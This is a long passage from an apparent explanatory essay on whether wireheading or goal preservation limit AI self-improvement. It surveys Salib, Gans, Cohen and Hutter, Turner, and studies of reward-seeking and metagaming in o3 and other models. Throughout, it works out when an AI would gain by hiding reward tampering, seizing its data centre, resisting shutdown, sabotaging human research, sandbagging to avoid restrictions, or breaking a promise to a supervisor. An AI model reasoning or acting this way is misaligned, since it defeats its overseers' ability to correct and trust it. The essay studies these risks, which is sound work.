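| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

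Salib expects AIs to recognize that a more intelligent machine might be dangerous before they can build one, and to be able to build one before they can align it. He thinks easier abilities will generally arrive before harder ones. Most people can follow the argument for the danger, but few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

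Salib's argument depends heavily on this condition. Developers now use AI for much of the programming behind its successors, as Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of its code shows, and they have not waited for a solution to alignment. These systems work under human direction, so this does not refute Salib, but an intelligence explosion could run on systems that never get to decide whether to continue. Salib recognises that people might use narrow AI with no awareness of its own goals to improve other AI. He calls this a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement, because his argument is about systems that act for their own reasons.

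He also considers whether AIs that wanted to stop could do so together. Competition pushes human laboratories to continue, but he thinks a few AIs might cooperate better, for example by showing each other their code. They might even sabotage human research by putting errors into data or programs, to keep people from building a more capable rival. This is the most speculative part of his case, because it assumes AIs that can act against their developers over a long period but still can't align a successor.

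### Which helpers would an AI switch on?

The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used a formal model to reach a narrower conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In his model economy, any agent can take everything from a less powerful one, and a paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that this AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

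Suppose the paperclip AI has metal for 100 paperclips. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will become stronger and take the metal, and the paperclip AI will end up with no paperclips. So it leaves the power-seeker off. It does switch on a research AI that finds ways to make more paperclips from the same metal, because the research AI can't seize anything. The research AI won't switch on a power-seeker either, because the power-seeker would take its resources.

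Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could program the power-seeker to hand over what it takes and then stop. He doubts this would work, because the power-seeker could never be certain that its job was finished, and switching itself off would be irreversible. It would therefore keep gathering power, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

Salib calls both of Gans's assumptions debatable, and Gans grants that the result disappears if a single AI can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal. Even if the assumptions hold, they do little to limit an intelligence explosion, because the paperclip AI willingly funds research. Gans's model limits the seizure of resources, but it limits the growth of intelligence only if research AIs eventually become dangerous to whoever runs them, which Salib's argument suggests could happen.

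### Improvements that leave the goal alone

An AI could become more capable in many ways that pose little risk to its goal. The simplest is copying itself, since a million exact copies would start with the same goals and could work in parallel. Salib objects that copies with a goal like "maximise the metal that I bend" would be rivals, and that large groups often act in ways that none of their members want. His first objection doesn't apply to an AI that wants there to be more paperclips, whoever makes them. An AI could also limit both problems by deleting each copy when its task is done.

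Faster hardware also leaves the program unchanged. Salib accepts that this is a relatively safe improvement, but thinks it might require a chip factory, which people would notice. He also warns that a very fast mind might develop different priorities, since it would find the ordinary world painfully slow. But an AI could rent existing computers long before it needed its own factory, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change what it wants.

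An AI could also make small changes that it can check. It might replace one calculation with a faster one that provably gives the same answers, which avoids the problem with Löb's theorem because the new part makes no decisions. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) notes that AI systems such as AlphaEvolve already discover algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure for building AI. For riskier changes, the AI could keep a backup and test the new version before trusting it. The old version would have to control the test, because a new version with different goals would have no reason to restore the old one.

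It isn't clear how far such improvements can go. If the largest gains require retraining or a new design, a cautious AI will reach a point where it has to risk its goal or stop. It may reach that point later if its goal is simple, because it is easier to check that a successor still aims to make paperclips than that it still understands human welfare. In that case, a paperclip maximiser could keep improving after caution had stopped the AIs that people most want to succeed.

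### One motivational defeater for another

The goal-preservation reply introduces a new motivational defeater, but a weaker one than easy satisfaction. An agent that has set its utility function to "return 1" has nothing to gain from becoming more intelligent. If an agent instead distrusts its successors, it still wants to become more capable, and it is held back only until it learns how to check their goals. Until then, it has a reason to study that problem, and to make copies of itself and acquire computing power in the meantime.

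An agent also has to weigh the danger of waiting. The chess agent that earned 0.9 per step could accept a rewrite that would raise this to 0.95, or cut it to 0.1 if the rewrite scrambled its goals. It accepted only when the chance of failure was below about 6%. Suppose that if it waits, there is an even chance that its developers will replace it with a machine that doesn't care about chess, and that replacement would also leave it with 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.5 on average. If the rewrite would prevent the replacement, the agent should accept any chance of failure below about 53%. Salib mentions replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is just as much a reason for them to improve themselves quickly.

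The desire for more intelligence isn't universal either. Bostrom expects an agent to prefer less of it when it can rely on expert advice, or when thinking takes more resources than it saves. His example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva, attaches itself to a rock, and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks an agent would value greater intelligence very highly at least when its goals have almost no upper limit and it could become the first superintelligence. That agent would gain the most from its next improvement, but it would also lose the most if its successor had different goals.

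## Would an AI that had wireheaded stop seeking power and intelligence?

The argument's fourth premise, that a wireheaded agent has no reason to improve itself, holds only if the corrupted signal lasts. An agent that plans ahead would expect its developers to repair the reward program or switch the machine off.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau addressed this problem in the same paper as the delusion box. They placed the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could read and overwrite it, and called this feature mortality. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, which for them means keeping its code intact.

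It is easy to see why. Once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only by losing the code that collects it. The value of a plan becomes

value = P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …

where P₁ is the probability that the agent is still intact at the first step, P₂ at the second, and so on. Its actions now matter only through these probabilities. A cleaning robot with a photograph taped over its lens would be indifferent to the floor, but not to a person walking over to remove the tape.

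Everitt and colleagues call one possible result of goal self-modification a "survival agent". In their worst case, a hedonistic agent that has made its goal trivial cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, and it might be hard to stop. They point out that computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents, are already hard to get rid of.

But a virus survives by copying itself and hiding, and it never becomes more intelligent. Whether a wireheaded AI would want to become more capable depends on what threatens it and whether being more capable would help.

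### When somebody might stop the AI

In the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on was worth 60 to the software-writing AI, improving itself was worth 69, and tampering was worth 90.

Now suppose that the developers check the reward program at random. At every step after the tampering there is a 1% chance that they notice and switch the AI off for good, after which it receives nothing. A reward one step further away now counts for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 as much, because the AI has to discount it and also has to survive to collect it. The corrupted reward is therefore worth about 50 from the moment it starts, instead of 100. Allowing for the 10 steps needed to reach it, the value of tampering is

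0.904 × 50 ≈ 45

This is less than the 60 from carrying on, so a small chance of detection has made tampering the worst of the three options.

The AI also has a fourth option. It can spend 50 steps improving itself, at a reward of 0.30, and tamper afterwards. Suppose that the improved AI needs only 2 steps to change the reward program and can hide the change so well that nobody can stop it. Since 0.99⁵² is about 0.593, this plan is worth

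11.8 + 0.593 × 100 ≈ 71

Improving and then working honestly is worth 69, so the best plan is to become more capable first and cheat later. For the first 50 steps, the AI behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to do better work.

The advantage is small, and it depends on near-perfect concealment. If the developers still had more than about a 0.03% chance per step of catching the improved AI, honest work would again be the better choice. If the corrupted reward were safe, the AI would have no reason to improve further, so wireheading would still limit its intelligence. But the AI would stop improving only once it could defeat its developers' checks, so wireheading would do little to keep AI manageable.

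### How much is more safety worth?

Perfect safety is unrealistic for a wireheaded AI, because hardware fails and power stations shut down even when nobody is looking for it. The next table shows the value of a corrupted reward under various risks, as a share of its value if it were certain to last.

| Discount factor | 1% risk per step | 0.1% risk | 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
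| 0.99 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The impatient agent in the top row is already close to its maximum. The patient agent in the bottom row has only 1% of the maximum at the highest risk, and it gains a lot from each tenfold cut in the risk. How far ahead an agent plans depends on the length of its steps as well as its discount factor. With one step per second and a discount factor of 0.9999, an agent gives a reward two hours away about half the weight of an immediate one, so at that speed even the agent in the bottom row doesn't plan for centuries.

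These percentages are also the chances of success above which an agent should gamble. Suppose the wireheaded AI could try to seize control of the data centre it runs in. If it succeeds, nothing can threaten its reward, and if it fails, the developers switch it off. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of 0.1% already has 91% of the maximum, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 91%. The patient agent under the same risk should try if its chance is above 9%.

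Some protective steps don't put the reward at risk. An AI that has fixed its reward at 1 keeps receiving it while it works on something else, whereas an AI still earning its reward honestly would lose some. If the signal is certain to last, the wireheaded AI is indifferent to an upgrade that doesn't interrupt the reward, but if there is any chance the signal will end, it prefers such an upgrade when it reduces that chance, even slightly.

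An agent might also not discount the future, and maximise the probability of staying at the maximum forever. Any constant risk of failure would then leave it no chance of success. A risk of 1% per year gives a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the agent could instead halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, its chance of lasting forever would be about 98%, so it would always have a reason to keep reducing the risk.

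Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers score agents in a similar way, by how probable an action makes the agent's survival until the end of time. They use this score in a framework for defining the most flexible and self-improving agent for a given family of environments. Surviving in a demanding environment can require a great deal of ability.

### The magic box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne used this reasoning to argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would take control of its reward and then compete with people for the resources to protect it.

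Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in an article for The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so it can't tell which one its future rewards will match. To find out, it can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

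The agent in this story learns by experiment what its reward depends on, rather than valuing the camera from the start. A more capable agent would be better at the experiment.

Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI that has put a 1 in front of the lens would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera goes on seeing a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans could all damage the camera, and the AI could always use more energy to reduce those risks. It would want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera, which would leave none to keep people alive.

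Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind this in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias in favour of the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the physical signal.
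4. It can test which goal is right, and by its own estimate the test costs little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four give the agent a reason to test its reward and then pursue the signal. The catastrophe also requires the last two, which are that the agent can gain that much power and that it can win against the people who resist.

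### Where the assumptions could fail

Cohen acknowledges that an agent that has only ever played chess might have a strong bias towards the intended goal, because "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Such an agent might never consider the memory cell. Cohen doubts that this will protect anyone for long, because most economically useful work requires a model of the real world.

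An agent that looks only a short way ahead may decide the test isn't worthwhile, since the experiment would take up much of the future it cares about. Other agents could be unable to run the test at all, such as one Cohen describes that no longer sees its reward and knows this. It would have to weigh both theories, so it might put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Because the reward cannot go above 1, neither aim would completely outweigh the other, and the agent would wirehead while still doing its job.

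Cohen had also designed an agent that works in a sealed room with its human operator and cares only about reward before the session ends. Tripwires end the session if anything threatens the seal. The agent would gain nothing by trying to seize a power station, for example, because it could not reach one before the session ended. Cohen expects few developers to use such a room unless a law requires it.

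His figures are deliberately optimistic. He allows a 30% chance that the assumption about an easy test fails for at least 30% of the very advanced agents built by people who take no care to avoid the problem. He gives only a 10% chance that every such agent avoids the problem because at least one assumption happens to be false. These are personal judgements, and his forecast depends heavily on the last one.

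### What critics dispute

Some critics deny that an advanced agent would try to maximise reward at all. Cohen reports asking critics on Twitter how an agent could master one unfamiliar video game after another without testing theories about where its reward comes from. They answered that it would do so as people do, by starting with expectations about what counts as success and updating them for each game. Cohen considers his argument conclusive. It shows that a good player must learn what produces a high score, but a player can learn that without wanting to tamper with the scoring. Whether training produces agents that want to tamper is partly an empirical question.

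In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

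This objection has less force against a pure wireheader, which has no other values to hold it back, but it matters a great deal for an agent that wants other things besides its corrupted reward. Suppose the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 0.1% risk also dislikes harming people, and would count seizing the data centre by force as a loss of 20. Perfect safety would gain it only 9, so it would leave the data centre alone. The patient agent under the same risk would gain about 9,000, so a loss of 20 wouldn't stop it. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping", meaning that an agent can achieve enough of one goal to outweigh the disvalue it places on disempowering people. He thinks the usual evidence, much of it from very simple systems, does not show that developers will build and deploy agents like this.

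He also argues that language models understand moral reasons and instructions well enough to avoid crude misreadings of a goal. That may be true, but a wireheader could understand exactly what its developers wanted and still pursue the reward signal.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but warns that the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. A wireheaded AI might hide a small copy of itself on a forgotten server or try to take over an electricity grid, and each option would protect it from some dangers and expose it to others. Knowing that the AI wants to survive doesn't tell us which it would choose, and an open grab for resources is likely to get it noticed. Cohen accepts this last point, since he expects a successful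 plan to stay hidden until people can no longer stop it.

The magic box argument also covers only AIs capable enough to take over the world, which is what Cohen means by "sufficiently advanced." He doesn't think a human-level AI would be an existential danger except by helping to create a more advanced one. His argument is about how a very capable wireheader would use its abilities, so it doesn't settle whether a moderately capable one would go on to acquire them. The example of the software-writing AI gives one reason it might, but only if the AI expects its improvement to make the tampering safer.

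### The top of the scale and the off switch

If the reward has no upper limit, as with Slate Star Codex's cancer-curing AI, the agent has a reason to keep seeking power and intelligence even when nothing threatens it. If the reward is capped at 1, an agent that has reached the cap can gain only security, and each further gain is worth less than the one before.

Lowering the maximum doesn't help much. Developers could decide never to award more than 0.9 and treat anything higher as proof of tampering. Cohen points out that an agent that learned about this check would give itself the highest reward that wouldn't trigger it.

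How an agent counts the time after a shutdown matters at least as much. The AI in the example receives zero reward once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. An agent that maximises its average reward over only the steps when it is running loses nothing by being shut down, because its average stays at 1.

The position of zero on the reward scale can also change the result. Suppose the developers subtract 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0, but a machine that is off still counts as receiving 0. A corrupted reward of 0 is then no better than being off, so a wireheaded AI gains nothing by preventing shutdown. But the honest AI that used to earn 0.60 per step now earns −0.40, or −40 in total, so it would try to get itself switched off.

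Designers could instead build the agent to plan as though nobody will ever press the off switch. Such an agent makes no effort to protect the switch. Cohen warns that it might still create a helper program to guard its reward, and the helper would keep running after the original machine was switched off.

### Content whatever happens

Some wireheaded agents might stop seeking power and intelligence, because an agent that looks only a short way ahead has little use for long projects. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, everything after step t can change the agent's total by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 100 is worth less than 0.0003 out of a possible 10, so the agent would give up almost nothing now to prevent a threat that far away. It might still act when the threat came close, but by then it would have little time to build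 anything elaborate.

Goal self-modification can also make an agent inert. Everitt and colleagues left open the question of when an agent with a trivial goal would not care about being shut down, but their formulas suggest an answer. Suppose the chess agent has set its utility function to "return 1" and its developers want to restore its old utility function.

If the developers restore a hedonistic agent's old goal, its score will fall from 1 per step to about 0.5, because it judges the future by the goals it will have then, so it has a reason to keep them away from its code. An agent that scores the whole future with its present function gives every future a 1, including those in which the developers restore its old goal or, if the function also applies to a world without the agent, switch it off. Such an agent has no reason to protect itself or its goal, or to become more intelligent. A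 realistic agent would not choose this goal, but an ignorant one could adopt it by accident, or a programming error could give it to an agent.

An agent that values every future equally could do anything, because it has no reason to prefer one action over another. In practice, it would most likely stop doing useful work, although programs it started before the change might keep running. For such a system, wireheading would be a real but fairly harmless limit on self-improvement.

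### Which wireheaders would keep improving

Wireheading therefore limits an agent's ability only if the reward has a maximum and the agent has no use for more protection. This could be because its reward signal is already beyond anyone's reach, because its planning horizon is too short, or because it doesn't count being shut down as a loss. If none of these is true, the agent has a reason to become more capable whenever that would make its signal safer at an acceptable risk.

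The risk may also grow if the agent stays the same. Developers improve their monitoring, which could expose an agent that was once well hidden, and rival AIs may want the same computers. The agent could therefore need regular improvements just to keep its chance of being stopped at 0.1%.

Like a paperclip maximiser, it would also have a goal simple enough to check for in a successor.

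## Do trained language models pursue reward?

The wireheading agents described so far pursue reward because a theorist wrote that aim into the formula they use to choose actions. Nobody writes such a formula into a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a language model has aims, they come from its training.

### What reward does to the weights

A language model is a neural network, a large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Then they adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a set of automatic tests that run the model's code, or a second model trained to imitate human ratings.

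In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same task several times. For each attempt, a training program changes the weights by

α × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes this attempt more likely)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the model tries a programming task eight times, and two attempts pass the tests and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25. The program pushes the weights towards each successful attempt with a strength of 0.75, and away from each failed one with a strength of 0.25.

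The cleaning robot in the introduction received its reward along with its sensor readings, but a language model normally doesn't see its reward. After the model has finished writing, the training program uses the reward to adjust the model's weights slightly, and the next attempt starts from a fresh prompt. The model could go through its whole training without reading a single reward, although it may see clues, such as a message that a test has failed.

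The update also doesn't depend on why an attempt scored well. One attempt may pass because the model understood the problem, and another because it guessed what the tests would check. Training reinforces both equally, strengthening whatever produced each one.

### Turner's case against reward as an aim

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. His example is an AI that a person rewards, by pressing a button, when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the AI that recognised the rubbish and carried it to the bin. Even if the AI later works out that the button causes the reward, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its concern with rubbish, not with reward.

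Tampering that never happens in training never earns a reward, so training doesn't push the model towards it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering each time it attempts a task, and training consists of 10,000 attempts. The chance that it tampers at all is about 1%. Rewarding its honest attempts will, if anything, make tampering a little less likely, since the probabilities of everything it might do must add up to 1. But if it does tamper and is rewarded for it, the next update will make tampering more likely. Turner advised keeping the reward button away from the AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

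Some mathematical results guarantee that a reinforcement learner will eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these results require conditions no real agent meets, such as trying every option. If they applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Another objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people don't spend their lives trying to maximise copies of their genes. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

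He also expects an AI that cares about rubbish to foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about pressing the button. It would refuse for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to stop wanting paperclips. This adds a second obstacle to wireheading, but it depends on the AI understanding its own training.

Much of the earlier debate did not address this question. Salib, for example, begins by treating an AI's final goal as the objective function its programmers wrote. If Turner is right, the accidental goals that Salib discusses later are the normal case.

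Turner's argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the formula above, and he accepted that AIXI would wirehead. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer known as gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that searches possible futures for the most predicted reward does use reward in its calculations. But language models are usually trained with the kind of method Turner had in mind, so gwern's objection doesn't undermine Turner's argument about them.

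Turner later gave up one of his supporting arguments. He had reasoned that an AI would learn to care about other things before it had any concept of reward, as children grow attached to their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is pretrained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can reason about what would score well on its first task, and if that reasoning helps it score well, the update will reinforce this way of reasoning.

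### Why a model might learn to aim at the score

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its argument on what the researcher Ajeya Cotra called situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise which of its general knowledge applies to itself and to use that knowledge when it acts. A model with a lot of situational awareness would know that it is a machine-learning system, roughly how people train it, and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. A version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on these topics. This shows only that the model had the knowledge, because answering questions about training is easier than using the answers at the right moment.

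Ngo and colleagues expect such a model to behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in the scoring only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Punishing the model for the exploits that supervisors catch could make this worse, because it would learn which ones they miss.

Training favors aims that apply to every task. Wanting a high score helps a model with programming, essays and arithmetic, while wanting to write clean code helps only with programming. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, but pointed out that training selects equally strongly for anything else that always accompanies reward. An aim such as "do what the user wants" also applies to almost every task.

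So the tasks that matter most are those where the two aims lead to different behaviour. Suppose that in 200 out of 10,000 training tasks the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, such as a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. A model that aims at the score does better on those 200 than a model that aims to serve the user, and no worse on the rest. If developers repaired those graders, both models would earn full marks, so training would favour neither.

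Reward is also only one thing a model might learn to want. Ngo and colleagues give equal weight to this possibility and to a model learning a goal that was only correlated with reward, like the AI that kept collecting useless keys. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, has argued that a model could score well in order to achieve a different goal. If performing well in training helps a model gain power later, very many goals would lead it to perform well.

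Predicting whether such a model would wirehead requires separating these cases. A model that values the score for its own sake satisfies the argument's first premise, that the agent values the signal of success regardless of what produces it. A model that earns high scores only for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining, does not. It would stop caring about the score once the score no longer affected its future, and it would have strong reason to become more capable.

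Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the first case further. It considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the aim is simple and requires no extra chain of reasoning to connect it to good performance. But other aims share both advantages. A model might want high reward on the task in front of it. Redwood Research's later *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes itself as speculative, suggests that a model might want training to strengthen each individual action it takes.

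If a model corrupted its score, but its developers noticed and discarded the false score before updating the weights, a model that wants high reward on the current task would still be satisfied, while one that wants training to strengthen its actions would gain nothing. Neither has an obvious interest in a reward signal that lasts for centuries, so neither closely resembles the patient agent that builds a fortress around its camera.

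### Three models with the same score

Consider three models that all write programs that pass their tests.

| Model | Why its programs pass | What it does if it learns that the grader now prefers something its developers dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It works out what the grader rewards | Switches to what the grader prefers |
| Task-learner | It tries to write a program that works | Goes on writing programs that work |
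| Creature of habit | It repeats routines that scored well in training | Repeats the same routines, whether or not they still score |

Cheating alone doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward. A simulated robot claw learned to hover between a camera and a ball, which made human raters think it was holding the ball, but nothing suggests that it had any concept of raters. A language model could similarly learn a routine such as skipping difficult tests and apply it everywhere without pursuing reward.

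Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it. In March 2026, OpenAI examined the reasoning of its model o3 at successive points in a stretch of training that concentrated on capabilities and came before any safety training. It looked for what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task itself hadn't raised. The share of such reasoning rose on tests of ability and on tests of good behaviour. On the behaviour tests, explicit remarks by the model that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

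The model wrote about "watchers" and a "scoreboard", and searched its files more often for a grader it assumed was there. On one test its reasoning didn't get longer overall, so the increase wasn't just because the model was writing more. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training throughout, so the model usually thought about the grader without cheating it.

Such remarks are also hard to interpret. A model that writes "I want a high reward" may value reward, or it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. Some of o3's reasoning was so tangled that OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model believed it was in training or in a test.

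Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in one scenario than in another. When the model was under pressure to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. When it had to admit that a programming task was impossible, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the large fall in the first scenario means that the model had better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its old reasons.

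Researchers can look for unwritten reasoning in a model's internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's work doing this for two versions of Claude. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the model's text never mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a written remark, because it shows that the representation helped produce the reward. But a task-learner might also pay some attention to how its work will be judged.

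### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI tried to separate the motives experimentally. They reasoned that a reward-seeker's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

Researchers couldn't test whether a model pursues reward simply by telling it what the grader likes, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and act accordingly. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users over graders because it thought graders would reward that choice.

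So they changed its beliefs by further training. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and that users prefer another. For the second copy, they implied the reverse. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had nothing to imitate. The measure of reward-seeking is

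(share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share of answers in style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The result is positive if the model tends to follow the grader, negative if it tends to follow users, and zero if it ignores both. A model that acts out of habit would score near zero.

It is essential to set the two parties' preferences against each other. In early trials the team described only one party's preferences, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by invented European laws because it concluded that the leadership must approve of them. Similarly, a model might follow the grader because it assumes that users want the same thing.

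The team checked the method on three models, which it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On the other three kinds of task, it misjudged the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the explanation also favours the team's own method.

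They then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points in the same capabilities training, on 14 sets of programming tasks. The tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or the law increased over training. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed much less, so the later versions had probably not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

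Another test concerned a more serious matter than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
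|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second scenario, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Habit wouldn't have produced such a sharp reversal in behaviour, and a model trying to follow its developers' wishes would have moved in the opposite direction.

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to pass by altering the test files. The grader's influence on one code-style choice, averaged over the three parties it was set against, rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so learning one way of cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general.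 The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, even though it had also learned to cheat.

The o3 results call for caution because they come from one training run and from versions that had received no safety training, and the tasks were mostly short. The increase was clear on some kinds of programming task and uncertain on others. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method repeatedly before it worked, so a result near zero on a new model could just mean that training on the documents hadn't worked.

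A more basic limit is that the experiments with invented documents defined reward seeking broadly. By their definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, which covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect something else. Following a grader's preference about quotation marks is also far from seizing control of the grader. The experiments didn't test for the stricter standard Turner has proposed, under which a model must reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, and must try to influence the reward signal itself.

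### Do models protect the values they have?

If models protected their goals as the theorists' realistic agent does, it would be hard to train them to seek reward. There is some evidence that models do protect their goals. OpenAI found that the released version of o3 sometimes deliberately underperformed after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on it, and that it seemed to do so partly to avoid them.

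But a language model doesn't choose its updates. The training program changes its weights whether or not the change serves its current goals, so the model can protect those goals only by changing how it behaves during training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that a model they had trained to follow a set of rules still learned to break them when later training rewarded it for doing so, though some effects of the earlier training remained.

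### How far today's models meet the first premise

Reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants, and sometimes less honest, but the effect varies with the task, the model and the stage of training. Turner's claim that training doesn't necessarily produce reward-seekers still holds, but his doubt that models would think much about reward looks weaker than it did in 2022. Nobody has shown that a widely used model values its reward above everything else.

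A mixture of goals greatly changes the argument about self-improvement. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which writes software and earns 0.60 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, gives 30% weight to its score and 70% to how good its software really is. If it could set its score to 1 instantly and permanently, it would do so. It would then get the full value of 30 from the first part, whatever it did next.

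The other 70% would still depend on its work. Carrying on as before is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42, and improving itself first is worth 0.7 × 69, or about 48. The AI therefore tampers with its score and then improves itself. It would make the same choice even if it cared 99% about its score and 1% about its software, because 69 is still more than 60, as long as the improvement doesn't put the corrupted score at risk. A model that mostly seeks reward can therefore still have a reason to become more capable.

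## What could a deployed language-model agent tamper with?

In training, a language model receives a score for every attempt it makes. After release, most models do similar work without any score changing them, so a model disposed to wirehead might have no reward to tamper with.

### Where the reward stops

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the signals used to score ChatGPT's models in training, such as whether a response is correct, safe and popular with users. During training, a model might edit a test file, find a phrase that the grading model overrates, or mislead a human rater. If this works, training updates the model's weights based on a false score.

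The developers then stop adjusting the weights, test the model and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may use feedback to build the next version, but conversations don't change the released model's weights, however good or bad its answers are.

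But many released models work as agents that run in a loop, using tools to read files and run programs, and reacting to the results. An agent comes across many things that resemble a reward, such as test results, notes about what worked before, and users' ratings. Some of these affect only what people believe about its work, while others are used in later training.

### The edited test

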